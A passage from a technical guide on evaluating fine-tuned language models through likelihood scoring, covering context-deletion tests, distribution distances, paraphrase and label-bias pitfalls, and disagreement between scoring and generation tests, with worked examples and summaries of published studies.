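A tester can check whether a model uses context by scoring the same reply after different versions of the conversation. The simplest version removes the context altogether, as Oyama and colleagues did with prompts. *LLM Microscope* (2025) calls the difference between a correct answer's log-likelihood with and without context the "contextual log-likelihood gain".

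Suppose a customer tells the shop's model that she ordered on Monday, asks about gift wrapping, and then asks when her parcel will come. "Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday" scores −0.6 nats after the whole conversation. If the score falls to −3.0 when the tester deletes her first message, that message made the reply 11 times as likely. If it falls only to −0.7, the reply is almost as likely without the order date. The customer would probably see the same correct reply in either case.

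If deleting a message leaves the reply's probability unchanged, then nothing in the message affected how likely the model was to write that reply.

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, applied this test to the dialogue models of their time. They used four collections of conversations and altered the history in ten ways, for example by deleting messages, changing their order or shuffling the words inside each one. They then measured how much the perplexity of the real next reply rose. Some of the results for everyday conversations were:

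| Change to the history | Recurrent model with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Keep only the last message | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Delete the last message | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Shuffle the order of the messages | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Delete all nouns | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Shuffle the words in every message | +2.82 | +0.15 |

The recurrent model is an older design that reads text one word at a time, while the transformer is the design behind today's language models. Shuffling every message barely affected the transformer. Its increase of 0.15 amounts to about 0.05 nats in total over a ten-token reply. Deleting the nouns had a much larger effect, so the transformer was using some of the words but made little use of their order.

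Increases in perplexity can mislead when the starting values differ. On a collection of artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling the messages raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.38, but the starting value was just 1.07. The increase is equivalent to 0.30 nats per token, nearly three times the effect of keeping only the last message in the everyday conversations. Testers comparing several collections should therefore convert the changes to nats.

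Sankar and colleagues trained these small models from scratch, and the transformer had only two layers. The results are useful as an example of the method but are weak evidence about current models.

### Sensible and senseless explanations

Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, changed the meaning of the context more selectively. In one conversation, somebody has found a buyer for a house, and the reply begins "Oh Boy! I'm so happy." Zhou and colleagues compared the explanation for this reply, "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy", with logically corrupted versions, such as "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house", and with gibberish made by shuffling, reversing or deleting words.

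A language model wrote about 6,000 explanations for 1,200 conversations. Three annotators all judged 1,560 of them relevant, plausible and not mere repetition, and only these were kept. The score was how often a dialogue model gave the fixed reply a higher likelihood after the valid explanation than after a corrupted one. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored between 90% and 100% on a sample.

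They also fine-tuned three of the models on conversations from the collections used in the test. The figures below average the results for the four collections equally:

| Model | Logical corruption, before | After | Gibberish, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 61% | 44% | 79% | 71% |
| BART-base | 56% | 59% | 41% | 65% |
| BART-large | 51% | 51% | 53% | 44% |

Fine-tuning on similar conversations did not teach the models to distinguish valid explanations from illogical ones. BART-base learned to favour valid explanations over gibberish, which a tester could mistake for an improvement in reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned BART-base on half the explanations themselves, in case the format was the problem, but its accuracy against logical corruptions stayed around 60%.

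Some of these low scores can be explained without assuming that the model misunderstood the conversation. It is already clear from the conversation that the speaker found a buyer, so even a model that understands it should barely change the reply's probability when someone adds a good or bad explanation.

A second test in the same study largely avoids this problem. It continues the conversation with "why" and compares the likelihoods of valid and corrupted explanations. DialoGPT gave the valid explanation a higher likelihood than gibberish more than 90% of the time, but a higher likelihood than logically corrupted explanations only 46% to 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. It also gave explanations containing a negation the higher likelihood in about 70% of the relevant pairs, so part of its score reflects a bias towards certain wording.

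### Replies that never needed the context

An unchanged score is evidence of a failure only if the reply should have depended on what the tester removed. For example, "You're welcome" suits almost any conversation that ends in thanks, and a reply about a shop's opening hours should keep its score when the tester removes an order date.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' messages in real chatbot conversations, excluding the first message in each. They found that 36.4% could be answered without any of the earlier conversation, and many others needed only the previous exchange.

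They also had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer with different amounts of conversation history, and GPT-5 judged the results. Replacing the models' earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often gave answers as good as those based on the full history, while deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. In one conversation, keeping the full history led to a bug. The user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for another, and the model carried over a setting from the first.

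A tester should therefore choose replies that a person could get right only by reading the earlier messages, and add some that should not depend on them. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) describes a way to find suitable tokens automatically, by subtracting a token's log-probability given only the last 32 tokens from its log-probability given the full context. If the difference is large for a strong outside model but there is none for the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model is probably missing something the context provides.

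### What recent tests add

Current models are much more sensitive to word order than Sankar and colleagues' transformer was. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to score fixed passages preceded by either intact or scrambled context. In ten collections of speech and writing, intact order improved prediction even when the context reached back nearly 1,000 tokens. The benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a message 500 tokens back should matter about a tenth as much per token as one 50 tokens back. A small effect from an early message is therefore normal. Barenholtz was studying language itself, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning preserves this sensitivity.

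In one control experiment, which used sequences of random tokens, perplexity fell as the context grew longer, even though the context contained nothing that could help. The difference between intact and scrambled contexts was close to zero, as it should be. Deleting messages can therefore lower a reply's score just by shortening the context, so it is safer to scramble them or replace them with irrelevant messages of the same length.

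Repeated words cause a similar problem. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a sentence becomes more likely when it has already appeared in the context, whether or not it is a good answer. If the shop's customer had written "I'm out on Wednesday", deleting that message might lower the score of "Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday" only because "Wednesday" no longer appears in the context.

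Other studies change one item at a time. *SCORE* (2026) removes a single claim from the documents given to a model and measures the drop in the average per-token probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters one of the model's earlier replies, then replays the user's recorded messages. It finds that some replies affect the rest of the conversation more than others, and that the effects of history remain after controlling for length. Changing one item at a time can reveal a message that has no effect on the model's output, which an average over whole conversations could hide.

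Greater sensitivity to context isn't always better. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) scores two fixed answers to the same question while varying material that the model has merely been exposed to, and finds that this can change which answer the model scores higher. If the model changed the shop's delivery date because the customer mentioned the weather, the context test would show a large effect, but the model would still be wrong.

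### Swapping the facts in the context

The pairing of Monday and Tuesday orders, which cancels out a preference for one weekday, also controls for most of these problems. The tester scores both replies after each order date. The log-likelihoods here are invented:

| Reply | After "I ordered on Monday" | After "I ordered on Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday. | −0.6 | −0.7 |
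| Your parcel will arrive on Thursday. | −1.0 | −0.9 |

When the order moves from Monday to Tuesday, the log-probability of "Wednesday" falls by 0.1 nats and that of "Thursday" rises by 0.1. The total shift towards the correct answer is 0.2 nats, so this model hardly uses the date. A model that used it properly might show a shift of 6 nats. The two contexts have the same length and format, so length and format can't account for the shift.

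The tester should calculate the same total for the starting model. If it was 5 nats before fine-tuning and 0.2 afterwards, the starting model took the date into account and fine-tuning taught it to write a stock reply instead. If it was 0.2 both times, fine-tuning never taught the model to use the date.

### Measuring a missing range of answers

To test variety, the tester needs a prompt with several valid answers and a target proportion for each. Suppose the museum wants its model to recommend the bus 50% of the time, the tram 30% and the ferry 20%, to spread visitors between them. The tester scores each answer, including its end token, converts the log-likelihoods to probabilities and divides each probability by their total so that they add up to one.

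Total variation distance measures how far the result is from the target. For a target distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they have no answers in common. With invented probabilities, the museum's results might be:

| Answer | Target | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
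| Bus | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Tram | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Ferry | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.20 | 0.46 |

For the fine-tuned model, the distance is ½ (0.46 + 0.27 + 0.19) = 0.46, so 46% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers. Fine-tuning more than doubled the distance, yet both models rank the three answers in the right order and give only valid recommendations. A tester who reads one reply, or checks only which answer is most likely, will find no fault with either model.

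Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked three chat models for a random number between 1 and 10. Gemma and Llama 2 each chose 5 more than 60% of the time, and none of the three produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to give the ten numbers equal probability, and all three came close. When they instead trained the models on a sample of 200 baby names, each model produced between 442 and 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, compared with between 129 and 225 before. Most of the names produced after training were not among the training examples.

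### Raw answers and clusters of samples

Open questions are harder to score because people can word the same answer in many ways. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 said newspapers and 4 said road signs. Jo trained the model on a tenth of the 8,714 questions and tested it on 80%, measuring its distribution of answers in two ways.

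The first method used the model's probability for the exact wording of each survey answer, without rescaling. Before fine-tuning, nearly all of these probabilities were close to zero because the model would usually have written something else. The survey's proportions add up to 1, so the total variation formula then gives a distance of about ½ × 1 = 0.5. After fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.45.

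The distance of 0.45 greatly understates the mismatch because the formula leaves out the probability the model gives to answers outside the survey. If the model gave no survey answer more than its target share, a distance of 0.45 would mean that the survey answers together had only 10% of the probability. In that case, counting everything else as one extra answer with a target of zero would raise the distance to 0.90.

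For the second method, Jo sampled 100 short answers to each question and grouped those with similar meanings, so that "umbrella" and "parasol" could count as one. He matched the groups to the survey answers, added up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divided by the total. These probabilities add up to 1, so the distance reaches 1 if no group matches the survey. The average distance fell from about 0.74 before fine-tuning to 0.67 on test questions and 0.60 on training questions.

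The 0.45 from the first method and the 0.67 from the second are therefore on different scales, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a better match. Scoring exact wordings misses synonyms, while grouping samples misses any answer that didn't appear among the 100. Jo sampled from only the six most probable tokens at each step, and such truncation alone can remove valid answers.

With the second method, about 30% of questions had no matching answer before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 20% of the test questions and 10% of the training questions still had none. A question counts as covered if even one group matches the survey, so a model that always said "magazines" would cover the question about reading. Its total variation distance would be 0.51, because it would miss everything the other 51 people said. To find out whether fine-tuning made "newspapers" more likely, the tester would have to score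 several wordings of that answer under both models.

In another experiment, Jo trained the model to match people's answers to multiple-choice questions about politics and society. He used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are, so confusing "a top priority" with "a lower priority" counts as a larger error than confusing two neighbouring options. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on test questions afterwards. Adjusting the starting model's temperature separately for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this required the correct proportions for those questions.

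Training for variety had side effects. After training on the political questions, the model did worse on most of the MMLU topics that Jo reported. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its short stories and often told jokes without a punchline. The study covers one very small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Teaching models to follow a distribution

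In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on random numbers would improve variety more generally. They used 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for one number from a named mathematical distribution. They trained on 24 types of distribution and kept another 12 for testing.

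Baldelli and colleagues compared two training methods. Soft-target training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, if the target is 12 with a probability of 0.3, 15 with 0.1 and 2 with 0.6, and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" with a probability of 0.4 and "2" with 0.6. After "1", the next token should be "2" with a probability of 0.75 and "5" with 0.25. Hard-target training draws numbers from the distribution and uses them as ordinary example answers. This avoids calculating token probabilities, but each example contains only one possible answer, so they used about ten times as many training steps for this method.

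Both methods reduced the distance between the models' samples and the target, typically to between a quarter and a half of its original value, including on types of distribution that were not in the training data. With equal numbers of training steps, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

The researchers then asked for random cities, foods, animals and other things that the models had not trained on. They sampled 100 answers to each of 102 prompts and counted how many were different. They also used NoveltyBench, which rewards answers for being both useful and different from one another, and a set of short tests of general ability. Each cell gives the result before training, after soft-target training and after hard-target training:

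| Model | Different answers | NoveltyBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11%, 49%, 36% | 3.39, 4.10, 3.85 | 0.68, 0.72, 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6%, 40%, 30% | 2.27, 2.86, 2.62 | 0.72, 0.68, 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36%, 19%, 18% | 3.39, 3.13, 3.18 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36%, 73%, 77% | 3.79, 2.18, 2.62 | 0.46, 0.33, 0.39 |

The share of different answers rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models. The average NoveltyBench score also rose significantly for 8 models, though not the same 8. GPT-OSS-20B gave twice as many different answers as before, but they were less useful.

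Baldelli and colleagues also counted how many first tokens were needed to cover 90% of the model's probability. This number rose for all 12 models after soft-target training. For Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 29 to 86, yet the model gave only about half as many different answers. The number of likely first tokens is therefore poor evidence of variety in complete answers. It also can't show which valid answers are missing, whereas scoring the full names of specific cities or foods would show this.

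The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on grade-school maths problems fell substantially. General ability also fell for most of the smaller models. The researchers suggest that training on short answers without any reasoning may have made the models reason less. Soft-target training also made seven models worse at writing multiple-choice questions in the required format. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models after soft-target training, which is evidence that the training did not simply spread probability over the whole vocabulary.

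A developer who trains for variety should also score prompts that have only one right answer. The museum may want its model to recommend the ferry more often, but it doesn't want the model to give different closing times.

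## False alarms, missed failures and how to check for them

A likelihood test can raise a false alarm by indicating that a model hasn't learned something it would get right. It can also miss a failure by passing a model that makes mistakes when it has to write the answer itself.

### Right answers that compete with each other

A model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. Suppose the museum closes at five, and its model gives these probabilities to complete answers (the figures are invented):

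| Wording | Right time | Wrong time |
|---|---|---|
| "5 pm" or "6 pm" | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "Five o'clock" or "Six o'clock" | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| "17:00" or "18:00" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A tester who scores only "5 pm" and "6 pm" finds the wrong answer ahead by 0.22 nats. But across all the wordings, the right answer is ahead by 0.85 nats, and the model will give visitors the right time in 70% of its answers.

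When this error is present, the margin usually changes sign if the tester rewords both answers. To catch it, the tester scores several wordings of the right answer and several of the wrong one, adds up the probabilities in each group and compares the logarithms of the two totals. Each score has to include the end token, so that the probability of "5" doesn't also include the probability of "5 pm".

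Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProFit* that training on a single example answer penalises valid paraphrases. If all the museum's examples say "17:00", the probability of "5 pm" might fall from 0.60 to 0.02 while the model still gives the correct closing time. Training on more wordings doesn't reliably fix this. When Liu and colleagues used three example answers per question instead of one, scores improved slightly on some reasoning tests but fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on a set of difficult science questions.

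No tester will think of every wording, but sampling a few dozen answers from the model is a quick way to find the ones it uses.

### Low scores on words that don't matter

Suppose the shop's reference text is "Your parcel should reach you on Wednesday", but the fine-tuned model has learned to write "will arrive". It gives "should" a probability of 0.01, "reach" 0.02 and "Wednesday" 0.95. The first two words add 8.5 nats to the text's negative log-likelihood and "Wednesday" adds only 0.05, so the total is high even though the model predicts the right day.

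Liu and colleagues found that this pattern is common. They had Google's Gemini-3-Pro sort the tokens of several answers to the same question into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which a writer could replace. They then computed each token's probability under Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens had a long tail of low probabilities and made up most of the low-probability tokens. The difference between the two distributions had a p-value of one in a million, but this doesn't measure how well probability predicts a single token's importance. The labels also depend on one model's judgement.

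The training method ProFit ignores every token whose current probability is below a chosen threshold. With ProFit, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were much closer, at 27.0% and 26.7%.

Despite this finding, low-probability tokens can be important. In the clinic's new address, the token with the lowest probability is "40", which is the only one that matters. Using ProFit on the clinic's letters might prevent the model from learning the address, because "40" starts at a probability of one in ten thousand and ProFit would skip it. Xu and colleagues did the opposite and improved word-for-word memory by skipping tokens that the model already predicted well. Their method is meant to help a model reproduce a text exactly, whereas ProFit is meant to keep it from copying an answer's style.

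The tester should mark the answer tokens by hand before looking at the scores. If a word outside the answer scores low, the tester can replace it with a more common one (such as "should" with "will") and score the text again to see whether the wording caused the low score.

### Correct sentences that score below common mistakes

GPT-2 gives the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower likelihood than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom have a reason to write about several moons. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how grammar and meaning both affect a sentence's probability.

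In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely someone is to express its message and how likely they are to make an error in doing so. Suppose one sentence in a million says that the moon emerges, one in ten billion says that several moons do, and one writer in a thousand drops the "s" from "emerges". The mistaken "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, ten times that of the correct "The moons emerge".

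Comparing the mistake with "The moon emerges" gives a very different result. If m is the message they share and ε is the probability of the error, then

log p(correct) − log p(mistaken) ≈ [log p(m) + log(1 − ε)] − [log p(m) + log ε] = log((1 − ε)/ε)

The message's probability cancels, and with ε at one in a thousand, the margin is 6.9 nats in favour of the correct sentence.

When a tester writes a wrong version of a sentence, it helps to ask what a reader would think the writer had meant. If the reader would think of something other than the correct version, the margin partly measures which message is more common. For example, "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" can look like a minimal pair because they differ by one letter, but most readers would take the second as a slip for "The moon emerges", which expresses a far more common message than the first.

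Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The log-likelihoods of the two sentences in a pair were positively correlated, as expected if the shared message has a large effect. In the English pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher likelihood about 80% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would outscore a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, regardless of pairing. With each of their five scoring formulas, which included corrections for length and word frequency, this happened at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

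Sceptics draw a different conclusion from such overlap. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, argue that if probability reflected grammar, ungrammatical sentences should stand out from sentences that are merely strange. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways:

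- a less frequent but normal phrase ("cold beer")
- an ungrammatical word order ("water cold")
- something odd but possible ("cold tears")
- something that makes no sense ("cold laptops")

Across eight models, the odd endings lowered the probability about as much as the ungrammatical ones did, and the senseless endings lowered it more. Leivada and colleagues conclude that differences in probability can't be used to infer what a model has learned about syntax.

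This result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' account, which predicts that a senseless message will have a low probability. Part of the effect may also come from the words themselves, since "water cold" reuses the original words and "cold laptops" introduces a new one. The study does show that a tester can't identify the cause of a drop in probability from the drop alone. A tester can draw a conclusion about grammar, a delivery rule or a fact from a pair only if that is the only thing that differs between the two messages.

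There is also evidence that models contain information about grammar that their string probabilities don't fully show. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with tokens inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in established English tests better than likelihood did, but was worse at separating plausible from implausible ones.

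The probe also worked on languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence above an unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for average log-likelihood. On Dutch minimal pairs, likelihood was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 86% against 84%. These results support using likelihood to compare sentences within matched pairs, but not to sort unrelated sentences into acceptable and unacceptable.

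Tests of fine-tuning therefore can't rely on a fixed score to separate learned texts from unlearned ones. A rule such as "anything below −50 nats is a failure" will reject correct texts about unusual subjects and accept mistakes about common ones. Vamvas and Sennrich's human-written translations caused a similar false alarm by making models seem prone to errors that they hardly ever made in their own output.

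### One label that always wins

In tests with a fixed set of labels, a model may score one label highest on nearly every question. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could classify statements as true, false or unknown given a set of rules. Each label was correct equally often, but the model scored "unknown" highest on 999 of 1,000 questions, so its accuracy was 33%. A probe trained on the model's internal values just before the label chose the right answer 83% of the time.

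Yan and colleagues corrected the scores by adding a constant to each label's log-likelihood. They chose the constants so that each label scored highest on about a third of a separate set of questions without answers. Only the differences between the constants matter, so three labels need only two adjustments. On one question whose answer was "true", the model scored "unknown" highest at −3.49, ahead of "true" at −5.89 and "false" at −6.18. The correction left "unknown" unchanged and added 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false". This put "true" first at −2.64, with "false" at −4.63.

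The same constants apply to every question, so they can't supply the answer to any particular one. Some of the results were:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with new vocabulary | Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| Logic puzzles with new vocabulary | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic in ordinary language) | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 67.8% |
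| ProofWriter | OLMo-2-1B | 36.2% | 56.6% |
| ProofWriter | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| ProofWriter | Pythia-12B | 34.3% | 33.5% |

Setting the constants with 25 unlabelled questions worked nearly as well as with 1,000. To check that the gains didn't come merely from using the three labels equally often, the researchers shuffled the corrected answers among the questions. On ProofWriter questions that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong, Qwen3.5-9B's unshuffled corrected answers were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the shuffled ones.

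The correction produced no reliable gain for Pythia and left Qwen3.5-9B at 63.8% on a set of adversarial questions where its scores had not collapsed. Using the method also requires knowing how often each label should be chosen. All the test sets here were balanced, but real questions often aren't.

Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures of expression. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the scores still contain information about which label is right, and they concede that this doesn't establish how the model arrived at that information. The failure also still affects users of any product that uses the same answer format and takes the highest-scoring label, because they will get "unknown" nearly every time.

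Counting how often each label wins reveals the problem immediately. Averaging the score per token, a standard correction for length, left the collapse unchanged. Scoring only the label's first token, instead of the whole label and a closing tag, raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 33.3% to 56.8%.

Label bias can also make fine-tuning look more successful than it was. Suppose fine-tuning teaches Qwen3.5-9B nothing about logic but stops it from favouring "unknown". Its accuracy on the puzzles could rise from 33% to about 60%, as it did with two added numbers. The margin gain cancels only a bias that stays the same during training. The tester should therefore correct both models for this bias before comparing their accuracy, and report the margin gain separately for each correct label. If the gain is +3 nats when the answer is "true" and −3 when it is "unknown", the model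 has probably learned only to prefer "true".

### How often scoring and generation disagree

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test directly. They studied misgendering, defined in their automatic tests as using the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text had already made clear. They tested six open models on "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

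A typical item states that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs and that Aamari was very stoic, then continues with "___ rarely showed any emotion." The scoring test fills the gap with each pronoun in turn and checks which gives the text the lowest perplexity. In the generation test, the model continues the text from just before the gap, and a program checks the first pronoun the model writes. The researchers converted three existing test sets to work with both tests.

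The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". This is a lot of disagreement, since two unrelated tests that each passed 90% of items would disagree on only 18%. On the set with items like Aamari's, the two results had a correlation close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. The correlation was much higher, between 0.40 and 0.76, on a set where the researchers had built the scored sentences from the models' own continuations. This suggests that the methods disagree partly because models would seldom write the sentences in the other sets.

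A short formal analysis in the study shows how the disagreement can occur. Scoring multiplies a pronoun's probability by the probability of the words after it, while a model that is writing chooses the pronoun before those words exist. With invented probabilities, Aamari's sentence might work out like this:

| Pronoun | As the next word | Rest of the sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |
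| Xe | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| She | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.00010 |
| They | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

"Xe" has the largest product, so the model passes the scoring test. When it writes a pronoun next, it chooses "Xe" only 0.15/0.50 = 30% of the time. In general, if p* is the pronoun with the best total score, the probability that the model writes a different one is

δ = 1 − P(p* | text so far) / Σ P(p | text so far)

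where the sum covers all the pronouns that fit the gap. Here δ is 70%. Even if the best-scoring pronoun were also the most likely next word, δ would be 60%, so the two methods can be expected to agree only when one pronoun has nearly all the probability. The formula assumes that a pronoun comes next and that nothing truncates the distribution. It also counts any change of pronoun as a disagreement, although two different wrong pronouns would both fail the test.

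Comparing the probabilities of the pronouns alone would have revealed this failure, because "He" has a higher probability than "Xe" before the rest of the sentence is included.

Some of the 20.2% comes from errors in the generation test. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the program missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text. It also raised false alarms, in one case because "them" referred to things rather than a person. A tester who finds a disagreement should therefore read the output before deciding which test was wrong. The study covers only English pronouns and doesn't compare models before and after fine-tuning.

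*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* fine-tuned each model three times on 9,000 examples, then scored 1,000 held-out reference answers in bits per byte. This measures how improbable the references are under the model, so lower is better. The paper also compared the models' own answers with the references using chrF++, a score out of 100 for how many short sequences of letters and words an answer shares with its reference.

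| Fine-tuned model | Bits per byte | ChrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.821 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.842 | 29.0 |

Likelihood separated every pair of models in the study. When the researchers resampled the test items, chrF++ separated every pair except Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The likelihood gap between those two was about 10 nats for a reference of average length. Gemma was only half as far behind Qwen on likelihood as Llama was, but its chrF++ score was clearly lower than Qwen's. So a tester couldn't have predicted the difference in output from the difference in likelihood.

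The study lists several possible causes but tests none of them. The models wrote from their own earlier words and were limited to 256 tokens. Each question also had only one reference, so a good answer in different words gets a low overlap score. Llama's output may be better than Qwen's in ways that chrF++ can't detect, or no better at all. Only people who read Nepali could settle this, and the study had no human judges.

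### Reference texts that help the model along

Teacher forcing gives the model the reference text's earlier tokens, which may contain hints that the model would not generate itself. Suppose the shop's reference text for an order placed on 28 February is "February has 28 days this year, so your parcel will arrive on 2 March." After the reminder about February's length, the model might give "2 March" a probability of 0.95. But if the model would normally begin with "Your parcel will arrive on", without the reminder, the probability of "2 March" might be only 0.06. The high score shows that the model can use the reminder, but it may still get the date wrong when it writes its own reply.

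Subramonian and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that one correct word in the text can make a model look better than it is on its own. In a second version of the generation test, they filled the gap with the correct pronoun and had the model continue from the end of the sentence. The models then tended to use pronouns more consistently across repeated samples, and the human readers found more correct pronouns.

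This kind of help typically appears in token-level scores as low probabilities at the start of the answer or at a key step, followed by high ones. To check for it, the tester can cut the reference text at several points and have the model continue from each. If the model gives the correct date when it starts from the first eight words of the reference but a wrong date without them, those words helped it. The tester can also score the answer after the opening that the model writes most often.

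### Answers the model never starts

A model can rank the right answer above the wrong one and still give neither. Suppose a pharmacy fine-tunes a model to add a warning whenever someone asks about a medicine that causes drowsiness. After the model's usual answer, "Do not drive after taking it" has a log-likelihood of −9 nats and "You can drive after taking it" has one of −17. The margin of 8 nats is excellent, but the model adds the correct warning only about once in 8,000 answers because it nearly always stops after its usual answer.

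Subramonian and colleagues saw similar avoidance in Llama-3.1-70B. The model wrote other pronouns correctly, but for people who use "xe" it often repeated the name instead of using a pronoun. The automatic generation test counted answers without a pronoun as correct, so a careless generation test can also miss this failure.

The Nepali study contains a starker example, from before fine-tuning. With one of the two prompt formats, Llama-3.1-8B gave the references a clearly higher likelihood than Llama-3.2-3B did, but returned an empty answer to 141 of 1,000 questions, compared with 4 for the smaller model. The researchers did not investigate why. An average over a long reference can hide such a problem. If a model has a 60% chance of ending its answer immediately, the remaining 40% could all go to the reference's first token, so this might lower the log-likelihood of the whole text by only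 about 0.9 nats.

The tester can catch this by counting ending the answer as one of the candidates. In the pharmacy example, the tester compares the probability of the warning's first token with that of the end token at the same position. If the model might change the subject instead of stopping, a sample of full answers is more informative.

### Reference texts the model has already seen

If a reference text was in the fine-tuning data, a high score may show only that the model memorised it, as happened with LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language. A large gain on the reference text with little or no gain on a careful rewording suggests memorisation.

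Searching for identical text is a necessary first step, but it can miss a lot of overlap. In the Nepali study, no instruction appeared in both the training and test sets, but three outputs did, and the researchers kept them. Three matches in a thousand items will hardly change an average, but three in a test of 20 could matter.

The study's data also came from a Nepali translation of Alpaca, a public collection of English instructions and answers. The researchers translated half of the test instructions back into English, and 92% of these closely matched an Alpaca instruction. The models may have seen the English originals in earlier training, and a search for the Nepali text would not reveal this. Having seen them could help a model with the content of its answers, though not with writing Nepali.

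A reference text that leaked into the fine-tuning data can inflate the margin gain, whereas one that leaked into the earlier training data may already score highly under the starting model. That leaves less room for improvement and can make fine-tuning look less effective than it was.

The best protection is to write new items after training and change the details that determine the answer. For the shop, it is enough to use an order date that appears nowhere in the emails. If the model memorised "Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday", it will still give Wednesday a higher probability than Friday when the new order date makes Friday correct.

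### A short checklist

- **Several wordings per answer.** Write at least three wordings of each right answer and match each with a wrong one. Add up the probabilities within each group, and look closely at any item where the margin changes sign between wordings.
- **Scores on answer tokens only.** Mark these tokens before scoring anything, and report their score beside the full total. With fixed labels, also count how often each one wins.
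- **A check for leaked references.** Search the fine-tuning data for exact and near matches, including translations. Then compare the gains on the original items with those on new items that have different details.
- **A generation test on the same items.** Have the model answer each prompt several times from the beginning, with the product's own settings. Read the answers wherever the two tests disagree, and count missing answers separately from wrong ones.
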